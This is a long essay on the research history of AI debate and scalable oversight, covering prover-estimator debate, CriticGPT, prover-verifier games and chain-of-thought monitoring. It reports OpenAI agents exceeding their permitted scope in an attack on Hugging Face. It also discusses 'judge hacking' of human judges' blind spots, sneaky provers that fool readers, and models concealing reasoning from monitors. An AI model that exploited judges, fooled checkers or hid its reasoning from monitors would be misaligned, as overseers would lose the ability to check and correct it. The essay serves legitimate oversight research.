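In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues offered the first guarantee for debaters with limited computing power. They treated human judgement as a black box that answers yes or no without revealing how it got there. The debaters' task is a set of instructions in ordinary language, some of which call for human judgement. A June 2024 post about this work, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, gives the example of combining the published studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. One step is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and deciding which flaws are clear takes judgement. An AI system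 that follows the instructions has to predict an expert's verdict each time, and having people check every prediction would be far too expensive.

In the debate, Alice writes out every step of the task, including the verdicts she predicts. Bob points to one step he thinks is wrong. The judge looks only at that step and decides. If Alice has made a mistake, Bob can find it by doing the task himself, since he can carry out every step.

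The theorem covers any task whose result people could check by going through every step. If the full check takes T steps, the honest debater needs computation roughly proportional to T, while the number of human judgements stays constant however large T is. The honest debater can win even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The researchers called the method doubly-efficient debate because both the honest debater and the judge do little work.

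Brown-Cohen and colleagues also fixed a flaw in the 2018 proposal that let a dishonest debater choose the outcomes of random events. Human judges do not always give the same answer to the same question, so in this version Alice states a probability for each verdict, and she and Bob draw the outcome together using a coin-flipping procedure that neither can rig. They formalised the main theorem for this case in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

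The protocol avoids obfuscated arguments because Alice has to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. A reader of the December 2020 report suggested a similar approach, in which both debaters write down their full arguments and then quote from each other's. The reply was that this works and is close to how one might run debate in practice, but can only solve problems in the complexity class MA.

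So the restriction remained. Suppose a model has learned a shortcut from its entire training data. Applying the shortcut may take a moment, while justifying it in human terms might take as many steps as the data has entries. It would help if Alice could write a short version of the justification and expand only the step that Bob disputes, but this is recursion again, and it allows obfuscation again. Alice can fill her short version with steps that neither debater can assess and make one of them false.

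The June 2024 post explored a way for Bob to test whether Alice is bluffing. In the factoring example, he could multiply two primes of his own choosing and ask a fresh copy of Alice where the factors of the result lie. If she doesn't know, she was probably bluffing about the original number too. The test only works if Bob can invent questions that look like the real ones and to which he secretly knows the answers, which isn't always possible. The post's counterexample uses a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so that nobody can work backwards from the output. For some puzzles based on such functions, it is hard to make up a puzzle together with its solution. A reader also pointed out that the copy of Alice might notice the difference between the test question and the real one and answer that it doesn't know. The reply conceded that the researchers could not yet formalise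 when two problems are similar enough for the test to be fair, but said a better protocol was on the way.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, June 2025) introduced that protocol. It keeps the recursion but changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, makes an argument, and Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part of it is to be true, instead of finding the flaw.

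1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the right answer is yes. Alice earns a small initial reward that depends on how far the two agree.
2. Alice splits the question into a few sub-questions. She also says whether Bob's probability for the question was too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the answers to the sub-questions, including how the answers depend on one another.
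4. The protocol draws a set of answers at random from Bob's probabilities and works out what they imply for the question above. Alice gains if this differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice chooses one sub-question, and the debate repeats steps 2 to 4 with it.
6. In the last round the judge answers the remaining question, and Alice gains or loses by comparing Bob's estimate with the judge's answer.

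Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The possible reward grows by a fixed factor each round, so an honest Alice who eventually catches Bob out recovers more than she lost earlier.

In the factoring example, Alice falsely claims that a large number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob has run a quick test and puts the chance that the number is prime at zero. He then gives each range a 10% chance of containing the smallest factor. These estimates are consistent with one another, so Alice gains nothing when they are compared. She could gain from a later round only if she knew which range contains the factor. She does not, so she gains almost nothing by lying.

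The protocol fails when Alice is honest. Suppose she is defending a true claim that holds only if all ten of its sub-claims hold. Bob, now dishonest, says the claim has no chance of being true because exactly one sub-claim is false, and he gives each a 10% chance of being false. He is completely wrong about the main claim but only ten percentage points off on each sub-claim, so Alice can win very little from him. The protocol can't distinguish this from the factoring case by the numbers alone, so it rejects Alice's argument here too.

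Honest arguments therefore need a property that the researchers call stability. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever the answer to each sub-question changes with probability at most ε, the answer to the main question changes with probability at most ρ times ε. Suppose the claim is that most published studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. For a chain of ten claims that must all be true, ρ is 10, and for a hundred it is 100.

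The theorem guarantees that if Alice has a ρ-stable decomposition and can answer all of its sub-questions correctly, an honest Alice earns on average at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the debate, whatever Bob does. It also guarantees that for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob, using not much more computation than she does, can keep her average reward close to that same amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. She therefore does best by answering correctly as often as she can. The second guarantee doesn't require stability, so if Alice uses an unstable argument, a good Bob can still stop her from profiting from a lie, but an honest Alice may lose as well.

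The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but gives no practical way to find him. Constructing him requires the correct answers, which are unavailable, so training would have to find him some other way. The bound on his size also grows by a factor of eight with each additional sub-question in a round. With ten sub-questions the factor is about a billion, so questions have to split into very few parts. The guarantee applies to the average over many questions, which may be good enough where an occasional wrong answer does little harm, the setting of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). The guarantee is also for a game in which Alice settles on a strategy and Bob then adapts to it, which is weaker than a guarantee that honesty is best whatever the opponent does.

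The original theorem also contained an error. An early preprint defined stability using the probability of each sub-claim given the others instead of its overall probability, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge in the July 2026 version. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake and became co-authors.

### How much the judge must read, and what the judge gets wrong

Another line of work in 2026 measured how much of a debate a human judge would have to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must look at to decide correctly. In its basic construction, Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and Bob gives the location of one that is wrong. The judge reads that location, the operation's result and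 its two inputs. The location takes about log₂(s) bits in a list of s operations, and the result and inputs take one bit each, so the total is about log₂(s) + 3.

They proved that debates with unlimited debaters and an efficient judge can settle exactly those problems for which the judge needs to read a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. Their headline figure for a million-bit input is around 20 bits, but that is the minimum for any question that depends on the whole input. By their formula, a computation of a trillion operations would need up to about 43 bits, which is still very few.

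However, the result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list limited debaters as an open problem. In an obfuscated argument, Bob doesn't know which location to give, so the judge's ability to check it quickly is little help.

The other line of work deals with judges' errors. Every protocol so far assumes that the judge answers the final questions correctly. If judges tend to find gloomy claims implausible, for example, a debater could phrase the claims to exploit this and be rewarded for it. In an undated talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Konstantinos Voudouris, the cognitive scientist on UK AISI's alignment team, outlined an analysis in which debaters steer arguments towards the judge's blind spots. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses the term "judge hacking" for AI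 systems exploiting such biases, citing a 2026 paper he co-wrote.

Voudouris proposed having a jury of people judge each debate. This helps if the jurors make different mistakes. Three jurors who each independently err 20% of the time reach a wrong majority verdict about 10% of the time. But Voudouris warned that juries can amplify error when their members share a bias. If the debaters find a question that each juror is inclined to get wrong, say 60% of the time, the majority is wrong about 65% of the time.

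Irving suggested a different approach in a May 2025 post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He assumed that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, though no one knows which, and proposed letting Bob change some of the judge's answers. Alice would then need an argument that survives a few wrong verdicts. Psychologists could test this assumption, but it may fail where it matters most, because debaters in training will look for the questions that judges get wrong.

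### Whether the problem is solved

Barnes responded publicly to the prover-estimator paper soon after it came out. She was impressed by the technical work, but didn't think it should change anyone's view much on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions into parts. She thought the title, which refers to avoiding obfuscation, was somewhat misleading and expected the researchers to change it. They have kept it, but in the abstract of the July 2026 version they claim only to mitigate the problem.

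A protocol should guarantee both that lies lose and that truths win. A defender of the new protocol asked Barnes whether she had already known that obfuscation threatens only one of these guarantees. She replied that she had always thought of it as a problem with guaranteeing that truths win. A judge can make sure that lies lose by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but will then reject many honest arguments too. Barnes did not think the new protocol solved the examples from 2020.

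I find her objection hard to answer on the theory alone, because the conditions under which the honest debater wins exclude the arguments she was worried about, which are long and fail if any step is wrong.

The protocol does cover questions where enough independent pieces of evidence support the true answer, because Alice can arrange them as a kind of majority vote, which makes her argument stable. When the researchers announced the protocol, they left open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice, and whether a judge could tell that three pieces of evidence are independent. Both sides wanted more experiments with people. Barnes asked for well-trained judges who engage deeply with the debates, and for a high standard of success, such as very reliable answers, rather than a statistically significant gain over some baseline. One of her correspondents agreed that the experiments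 since 2020 had mostly been too weak to detect obfuscation.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) improved the guarantee and identified its limit. In its protocol, Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and states which of them are true. Bob then calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in them, which he can do from the structure of the argument without knowing whether any sub-claim is true. If the conclusion is too sensitive, Alice loses. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that sub-claim, and so on until the judge settles the last one.

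Suppose Alice claims that a majority of 99 papers support a statistical assumption. If she says that 50 do, a single bad paper would overturn the claim, so Bob can have her argument thrown out. If she says that 66 do but the majority claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must be bad, so a random pick finds a bad one about a quarter of the time. With three levels of such votes there are 970,299 claims at the bottom, but a single debate still has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, and repeating the debate a few hundred times makes it unlikely that the lie goes uncaught. Honesty is now the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every individual question.

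Li and colleagues proved that if each step of an argument has sensitivity ρ (the same quantity as in ρ-stability) and the argument is d levels deep, no protocol can reliably find the flaw with fewer than about ρ^d judgements. This count includes the debaters' predictions of what a person would say, so the limit applies even though the human judge reads little. For an argument in which every step must hold, ρ equals the number of sub-claims at each level, and the bound is as large as the whole argument. Barnes and Christiano had suspected this in 2020, when they wrote that we can trust only arguments that are short or robust.

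*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies protocols with a single AI system and no opponent. One of its conditions is that the result must survive errors in a small fraction of the human judgements, which Li and colleagues describe as a special case of low sensitivity. The two approaches are rather different, but both need robust arguments, which suggests that the restriction isn't just a result of how debate works.

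The proof assumes that human judgement is a black box. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could avoid this assumption by reading the code of human judgement, but they leave open the possibility that a weaker assumption would do. They also suggest that a protocol might use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. Barnes had hoped in 2025 for a similar protocol, which nobody has produced, that would recognise when debaters can quickly find the faulty part of an argument, as they can with a proof about a primality test but not with factoring.

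So in theory a liar can no longer win through obfuscation, but it still prevents some honest debaters from winning. How much this matters depends on how many of the questions people care about have stable arguments. Arguments based on evidence from many separate studies are often stable, while mathematical proofs and computer code often aren't. For mathematics, the prover-estimator paper suggests requiring proofs that a machine can check and using debate for less exact claims.

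The obfuscated arguments problem that Barnes and Christiano found was real and lasting. Researchers at DeepMind, UK AISI and several universities also ran into it, and nearly six years later they had got around only part of it. The problem can explain why OpenAI stopped running debates between people, but not why nobody there took up the theory.

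## What OpenAI went on doing after 2021

If debate and amplification survived at OpenAI under other names, their distinctive parts should appear in its later work on supervising models. Three OpenAI papers from 2022 to 2024 come closest to including them, and people who had worked on debate helped write the earliest.

### Models that criticise summaries

William Saunders had contributed to the December 2020 report on obfuscated arguments, and Long Ouyang had worked on the first debates between people. Both then worked on *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), which describes training language models to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the criticism is that it doesn't mention that the kingdom is in a video game.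 One model learned both tasks, so it should be able to recognise as a critic any mistake it could recognise as a writer.

They then asked people to list as many faults as they could find in a summary, with or without eight criticisms from the model. Some of the summaries came from the model, some from people doing their best, and some from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw. Readers who saw the model's criticisms found about 50% more faults. The hidden flaws were a better test, because the person who planted a flaw could say whether a reader had caught it. Readers caught it 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The help doesn't seem to have made them careless, since the people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of readers' criticisms valid with help and 73% without.

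Saunders and colleagues kept the part of debate in which one side attacks the other's answer, but nobody replies to their critic. They acknowledged that a misleading criticism of a good summary may look the same as a fair criticism of a bad one. In a debate, the side under attack would have a reason to explain the difference. Their critic was also trained to imitate criticisms that people had written, not to win, so they thought it unlikely to come up with any that no person would have written. In debate, an opponent trained to win was supposed to find such criticisms.

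The theory survived better. Saunders and colleagues read the two moves in the 2018 formula as an answer and a critique, so an answer is good if no valid critique of it exists. The polynomial hierarchy in complexity theory ranks problems by how many of these alternating moves they need, and each way of training a model corresponds to a level of it.

| Training method | What people provide | What the model learns to give | Level |
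|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Examples of the task done well | What a person would have done | 0 |
| RLHF | Judgements of answers | Answers in which people find no flaws | 1 |
| Two-step debate | Judgements of critiques | Answers that attract no critique people accept | 2 |
| Two-step recursive reward modelling | Judgements of critiques, and of answers with a critic's help | Answers in which people find no flaws even with a critic's help | 2 |

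On this analysis, recursive reward modelling can solve the same problems as debate with the same number of steps. OpenAI could therefore prefer recursive reward modelling without losing anything in theory, as long as the company kept adding steps. Like the 2018 paper, the analysis assumes that the models have unlimited computing power.

Saunders and colleagues had already found a difficulty in practice. On summaries, their models were better at telling that an answer was flawed than at saying what the flaw was, and the gap did not shrink as models grew larger. On simpler tasks, critiques did better than direct judgement for addition and reading comprehension but worse for logic puzzles. When a critic can detect a flaw but can't identify it, the judge is in much the same position as when an honest debater faces an obfuscated argument.

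### A small test of debate

OpenAI's clearest published reason for putting debate second may be in an appendix to the same paper. Saunders and colleagues considered a two-step version in which one model answers a question, another criticises the answer, and a person accepts the answer only if the criticism is unhelpful. They did not train any models this way, but they compared two ways of picking the honest summary from a pair in which the other was misleading.

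OpenAI's researchers used the model's direct estimate of whether a summary had a flaw to represent ordinary RLHF. They represented debate by having the model write several critiques and taking the estimated helpfulness of the best one. Writing more critiques improved the debate score, but it stayed below the direct estimate and seemed to level off. They concluded that simple two-step debate would do worse than RLHF on this task. They also thought debate might be harder to get started with than recursive reward modelling, because debate needs a model that reliably judges critiques, while in recursive reward modelling a person can look at several critiques and ignore the bad ones.

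This is a weak test of debate. Summaries of short texts are easy to judge directly, which leaves an opponent little to add, and the helpfulness score may have favoured petty complaints over serious ones. Saunders and colleagues raised both points and said that larger models might change the result. Still, the test shows that researchers at OpenAI had looked at debate again in 2022 and had a technical reason for starting elsewhere.

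Two months later, in the statement that put recursive reward modelling ahead of debate and amplification, OpenAI also wrote that nobody knew of an alignment method that would scale indefinitely, and that one would probably be very hard to find. The company aimed instead to build an AI system that could do alignment research faster and better than people, and then to review its work.

This lowered the standard an oversight method had to meet. If oversight only has to work until a roughly human-level researcher takes over, a simpler method without debate's theorems may be enough. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike wrote that the summary experiment had made him much more optimistic about recursive reward modelling, because the critic had helped people so much even though it was not superhuman and the task was not hard.

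### The Superalignment team

In 2023 OpenAI gave this plan to a new team called Superalignment. The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then use large amounts of computing power to run many more. To train that researcher, it would use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems and study how models generalize from supervised tasks to tasks nobody can supervise. Leike told Filan that the goal was to finish by mid-2027, that he would lead the team with chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and that OpenAI had committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

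The announcement prompted the most direct public exchange about why debate had gone quiet. A reader asked whether interest had waned because of the obfuscated arguments problem. Someone from OpenAI's side replied that it was surprising people had taken the problem so hard, since there had never been good reason to expect debate, amplification or recursive reward modelling to scale without limit. They thought the problem was unlikely to be much of an obstacle to supervising alignment research for some time. They said debate had gone quiet because researchers weren't very interested in more toy tasks or human-only experiments, and language models had not been good enough to do much beyond writing critiques. OpenAI had tried a little of this in the early days of GPT-4.

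Christiano also answered that he still thought obfuscated arguments were a large part of the obstacle to scaling debate or amplification indefinitely, but he doubted that they had influenced most people's choice of what to work on. His main regret was that working on this kind of method with GPT-3 had been premature.

The models may also have been too weak, which is a separate explanation from people, obstacles and priorities. This accounts well for what OpenAI kept, since a model that can write a useful critique may still be unable to defend a position over several rounds. It also weakens the idea that obfuscated arguments drove the retreat, because the person best placed to say so declined to. But these are recollections from people explaining their own choices two or three years later, and "too early" explains a delay better than it explains why the company did not return to debate once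 its models improved.

The Superalignment team's first research paper, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details automated approach to supervising AI models* (2023), was *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). It is about how much of a strong model's ability developers can draw out with supervision from a weaker one. Debate tries to help the supervisor judge correctly, whereas weak-to-strong training leaves the supervisor's judgement as it is and relies on the stronger model to learn what the supervisor was trying to teach. If that worked well enough, developers would have less need for debate.

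OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, the month Leike resigned. When he left, he complained that the team had been short of computing power. His complaint is better evidence for the priorities explanation than anything from 2020, because he led the team responsible for scalable oversight and was describing resources that OpenAI had publicly promised. The team's two main papers on oversight appeared that summer.

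### CriticGPT

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved from summaries to computer code and from imitation to RLHF. Their critic, CriticGPT, is a model from the GPT-4 family that reads a question and the Python code ChatGPT wrote in answer, then quotes parts of the code and comments on what is wrong with them.

Contractors who normally rated ChatGPT's answers made the training data. Each inserted a subtle bug into the code, described it, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The contractor then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and CriticGPT learned to write the kind that ranked highly. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse. McAleese and colleagues suspected that raters agreed less often about which critique was better when they had no known bug to check against.

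Raters preferred the models' critiques to those of human reviewers more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs, and 63% of the time on ChatGPT's own bugs. The reviewers, who came from the same pool of contractors, reported a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did, as did ordinary ChatGPT when asked for a critique. McAleese and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times more computation in its initial training to match CriticGPT's detection rate.

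They also tried the critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data, mostly without code, that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a rater who could see the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of the supposedly flawless answers. The comparison somewhat favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged.

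The tampering step resembles debate, since a person hides an error and a model tries to find it. But it lasts one round, and the model that normally writes the code never learns from having its errors found. No one has a reason to expose the critic's mistakes either. CriticGPT was rewarded for critiques that raters liked, so a convincing account of a bug that didn't exist could also be rewarded. Models invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than human reviewers, although CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT. Reviewers who edited CriticGPT's drafts wrote more complete critiques than reviewers working alone, with fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT produced. Careful reviewers did part of the job that debate gives to an opposing model, but they can do it only while they understand the code.

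McAleese and colleagues did not present CriticGPT as a form of debate. They wrote that a single critique might be substantially weaker than debate or consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer and the judge can question it. They called their method only the first step of recursive reward modelling and did not know when a second step would be worth adding. They also hadn't tested whether a model trained on the better ratings would write better code, because the experiment was too expensive. They objected that most existing debate experiments used multiple-choice questions about short science-fiction stories. They thought oversight methods now had to be shown to work on realistic tasks, and were willing to use a simpler method to do that.

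### Provers and verifiers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, kept an adversary, which CriticGPT lacked. A large prover model writes solutions to school maths problems, and a smaller verifier model estimates whether each solution is correct. The prover is told at random to be helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover gets a higher reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky prover gets a higher reward for wrong solutions that convince it. The verifier then trains on solutions from earlier rounds, the prover trains against the improved verifier, and the cycle repeats.

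The aim was to make solutions easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues found that when they rewarded a model only for correct answers, people with limited time had trouble judging its solutions. When they trained with the game, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though only the small verifier had judged solutions during training. However, the helpful prover got fewer problems right than a model trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers called a legibility tax.

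People also became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. The verifier had trained against its tricks and people hadn't, so the game made the sneaky prover better at fooling human readers and the helpful prover easier for them to follow. Developers could use only the helpful role, but they would have to be sure the model stayed in it.

The researchers wanted the helpful prover to always give correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the verifier to reject every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. They proved that both conditions hold exactly when the players are at an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover responds as well as it can. The proof lets provers be any fixed rule for turning problems into solutions, which real language models are not, and nothing guarantees that training will reach the equilibrium.

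This guarantee covers much less than the one from 2018. Kirchner and colleagues compared their setup to a protocol for NP, in which the verifier only checks a solution. There is no reply and no narrowing down to a disputed step, so the game does not cover the harder problems that a longer debate could settle in theory. They saw a resemblance to a single-turn debate but thought the game was closer to consultancy, because their verifier looks at one solution at a time.

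The game also needs known correct answers to determine which solutions to reward. Kirchner and colleagues left the case without them to future work. Debate was invented for that case, so their result shows that a contest can make answers easier to check but leaves open whether it can supervise work that nobody can already grade.

### From critics to monitors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, described the company's approach in *An Alien Mind*. OpenAI now routinely uses AI to judge AI. During training, an AI system usually checks whether a model's actions fit a written specification, and the result determines the model's reward. Pachocki thought this worked well on average but could be brittle. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face earlier that year, they followed a rule against manipulating people but exceeded their permitted scope in other ways.

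He thought that being able to check whether alignment training has worked was arguably more important than the training itself. OpenAI's "primary bet" for doing this is chain-of-thought monitoring. Its models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers reward the results without rewarding or punishing the reasoning. Training then gives a model no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning, where a monitor can look for them.

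Pachocki reported that OpenAI can rely on this less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers do have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing it down. He hoped to improve matters partly with monitors that have direct access to a model's internal workings. The essay mentions neither debate nor amplification, though as a statement of priorities it doesn't rule out smaller projects on either. OpenAI's alignment blog lists the essay beside a method called LASER, which uses "recursive sampling" to pick out useful data for safety evaluations and has no evident connection with amplification.

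Monitoring and debate make nearly opposite assumptions. Monitoring depends on developers putting no pressure on what a model writes while it thinks. Debate puts every statement under pressure to persuade the judge, and an opponent is supposed to make lying a losing strategy. The trends Pachocki described all make it harder to keep that pressure off a model's reasoning, so they would strengthen the case for debate if its assumption holds.

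### People, name or method

OpenAI's researchers continued to use the word "debate" for a method other than critique, the one they were working on. Saunders and colleagues tested debate separately from their own method, and McAleese and colleagues listed it as a possibly stronger alternative. They would have had no reason to draw these distinctions if critique were debate under a new name.

The departures explain more, but they can't explain the choice made in 2022, because Saunders and Ouyang knew the debate work at first hand and still helped develop critiques first. That choice is best described as a change of method. OpenAI kept critiques, the part of debate that its models could already do and that helped the people rating their answers, and left out the exchange between two sides. It also published the first step of recursive reward modelling without the later steps that would have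 given that method debate's theoretical reach or amplification's repeated training.

Since 2024, OpenAI has also lost the team responsible for scalable oversight, and it says its main bet is now monitoring how a model reasons. It still supports outside research, including through a 2026 grant to the Alignment Project, a fund led by UK AISI.

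## Who took debate up: Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and universities

Debate spread beyond the researchers who developed it at OpenAI. The theoretical work followed Irving to DeepMind and then to UK AISI, but the experiments did not. Researchers at New York University (NYU) who had taken no part in OpenAI's debates published two debate studies in 2022, and NYU has remained one of the main places for this work.

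| Date | Where | Work on debate | Link to OpenAI's debate team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | NYU | Two studies with human judges | None |
| November 2023 | Google DeepMind | Doubly-efficient debate | Irving, one of three authors |
| November 2023 | NYU | Debates between people | None |
| Late 2023 | Anthropic and NYU | Early results from training language models to debate | Amodei and Askell worked at Anthropic but did not run the project |
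| 2024 | Google DeepMind | Experiments with language models as judges | None, since Irving had left |
| May 2025 | UK AISI | Research agenda and debate safety case | Irving |
| June 2025 | Google DeepMind and UK AISI | Prover-estimator debate | Irving |

Doubly-efficient debate came nearly three years after the December 2020 report on obfuscated arguments, and the two NYU studies are the main debate experiments from the years between. Several groups then published within a few weeks of each other, probably in part because language models had improved. Samuel Bowman, who worked with both NYU and Anthropic, said in late 2023 that models had until recently been too unreliable to debate questions about a long story. This agrees with what OpenAI's side said that year about why work on debate had slowed. Better models can't explain the DeepMind result, which is a theorem and needed no model.

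### Irving's years at DeepMind

At DeepMind, Irving led the Scalable Alignment Team, which, according to LawZero, worked on the safety of language models and of advanced AI in general. Debate was one of his projects. The main theoretical result on debate from his time there was doubly-efficient debate, which he published with Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras in November 2023, the month before he left.

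In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving (2026) recalls that when he moved to the UK government, he thought he was setting technical safety research aside to advise on policy. He had assumed that most of the research he wanted to do belonged inside an AI company, with its scale and access to the newest models. He now calls this "a bad take". He writes that some safety research does need full access to a company's best model, but that people inside the companies easily come to believe this is the research that matters, and so focus on a narrow range of work.

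Google DeepMind continued working on debate after Irving left. Its researchers published debate experiments in 2024, and Brown-Cohen led the work on prover-estimator debate there, with Irving contributing from UK AISI. In 2025 the company used the term "amplified oversight" for the general aim of having AI systems help people judge an AI's work, with debate as one method. The term resembles "iterated amplification" but doesn't imply using its training loop.

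DeepMind, like OpenAI, lost the person who devised debate, but DeepMind kept working on it. This may be because a co-author who was still proving theorems about debate stayed. OpenAI also still had people who knew the method, including Saunders and Ouyang, but they had moved on to critiques. Losing an author makes it easier for a lab to drop an agenda, but someone at the lab must also prefer a different one.

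### New York University and Anthropic

The NYU and Anthropic programme had the weakest ties to OpenAI's team. In his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman described it as a fork of the older ideas and credited the 2018 paper and later work by Irving, Askell, Barnes and others. He gave the talk around December 2023, judging by his remark that GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, was a couple of weeks old. Tamera Lanham at Anthropic helped him write the plan up as a coherent agenda. Ansh Radhakrishnan led the experiments with models at Anthropic, while Julian Michael, Salsabila Mahdi and David Rein ran the human debates at NYU.

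Bowman wanted to get reliable answers from a model to factual questions that no person could answer unaided. A human judge considers a question with two possible answers, and two AI debaters each have to argue for one. The judge's confidence sets the reward, so if the judge is 75% sure of answer A, the debater arguing for A gains a little and the other loses a little. Debaters must back factual claims with something the judge can check, such as a scientific paper or runnable code.

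The judge can also decline to decide, and should stay at 50% unless the case for an answer is complete, even if the debater defending it has been clearer and has answered every objection. Bowman did not mind if many debates ended undecided, provided the judge was right whenever confident. He called the plan's two safeguards, the judge's high standard of proof and the opponent's criticism, somewhat redundant, but wanted both because he didn't trust human reasoning to catch everything by itself.

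Bowman's version of debate is less ambitious than OpenAI's 2018 proposal, which was also meant for questions whose full argument is too large for anyone to read. He said a successful case would often be "pretty close to a proof", which the judge checks in full. This largely avoids obfuscated arguments, since a judge who can't check a step shouldn't resolve the debate. But it doesn't cover questions where even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for a person. Bowman said the theory still had open problems, and that researchers would have to return to it if such questions turned out to be central to safety.

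An audience member asked Bowman what happens if both debaters are confidently wrong because they lack the right theory. He answered that the judge must verify the evidence and the logic, not just pick the better performance, and that this would make reliable debates very long and expensive. Another suggested that, at the game's equilibrium, debaters might learn to hide false claims in people's blind spots. Bowman replied that a small group of heavily trained judges would use debate to check safety, and that he had no plans to offer it to ordinary users. He suspected that a careful judge who keeps losing to the same fallacy eventually learns to spot it, but said that "none of this works" if some blind spots survive all training.

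NYU also produced datasets for testing debate. The group's first, QuALITY, asks questions about stories that take 20 to 45 minutes to read. The debaters see the story, and the judge sees only the excerpts they quote. In a long enough debate they end up quoting the whole story, and the judge can ignore their arguments and read it. The group replaced QuALITY with GPQA, a set of questions written by people with doctoral-level training in biology, physics or chemistry. Experts from other fields did poorly on them even after searching the web for half an hour or more. A judge of GPQA debates lacks expertise rather than access to the text, which is closer to the situation that worried Irving, Christiano and Amodei in 2018. In 2023 the available models were too weak to debate GPQA questions, so Bowman's group had to wait.

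### How UK AISI divides up the problem

Irving joined UK AISI as a research director in April 2024 and later became its chief scientist. The first reason he gave in *Why I joined AISI* was that coordination is important and short of resources. The institute is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

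Debate came back into his work through safety cases. He writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he at first spent about 80% of his technical advising time on them. By the end he spent about 20% on alignment and the rest on the institute's other research. Some of the institute's teams can test existing defences, for instance by trying to break the safeguards that stop people using a model to make biological weapons. No comparable defence exists against a capable model that deceives its developers, so a safety case for such a model has to begin with an argument about why a training method should work.

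In May 2025 UK AISI published a method for finding and filling gaps in alignment proposals. Its alignment team takes a promising proposal, writes out the safety case that a developer would need to defend, and marks every step that has no evidence behind it. It then tries to restate the missing steps as problems that specialists in another field would recognise, and pays those specialists to work on them. The team expected most of these problems to be independent, so many people could work on them at once. It thought ten times as many theorists could work on alignment without running out of existing questions.

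Debate was the first proposal to get this treatment, and its gaps went to several disciplines.

- Complexity theorists could ask whether an argument that collapses after one small error can be rebuilt so that it tolerates some, as threshold theorems allow in other settings.
- Cognitive scientists could design and test the procedure by which people judge the last step of a debate.
- Machine-learning researchers could train models to sabotage their own training on purpose, and then look for ways to prevent it. They could also check whether AI debaters produce obfuscated arguments in practice, which nobody had established.

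The team started with honesty because a dishonest system could hide its other flaws, and because honest systems could do further alignment research without a risk of sabotage. Its theoretical work aimed for what it calls asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training process produces a system with a stated property, given enough data, time and computing power. The team was not close to having such a proof for debate.

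One reader of the agenda did not expect debate to work out but was glad that it led to subproblems that would be broadly useful. He objected that some of the agenda's notions can't be defined in advance. For example, every error looks systematic if the model of human judgement is detailed enough. Researchers would then have to develop such notions gradually or get them from other learned systems. The reply from UK AISI's side pointed to Irving's idea of assuming only that judges' errors are rare, though researchers would still have to show that this is true.

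### The debate safety case

Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and two colleagues, including Irving, published *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* the same month. It was the first detailed safety case sketch to argue that a system is trustworthy, and the first to rest mainly on theory about training. Earlier sketches had argued that a system was incapable of harm or that its developers could contain it.

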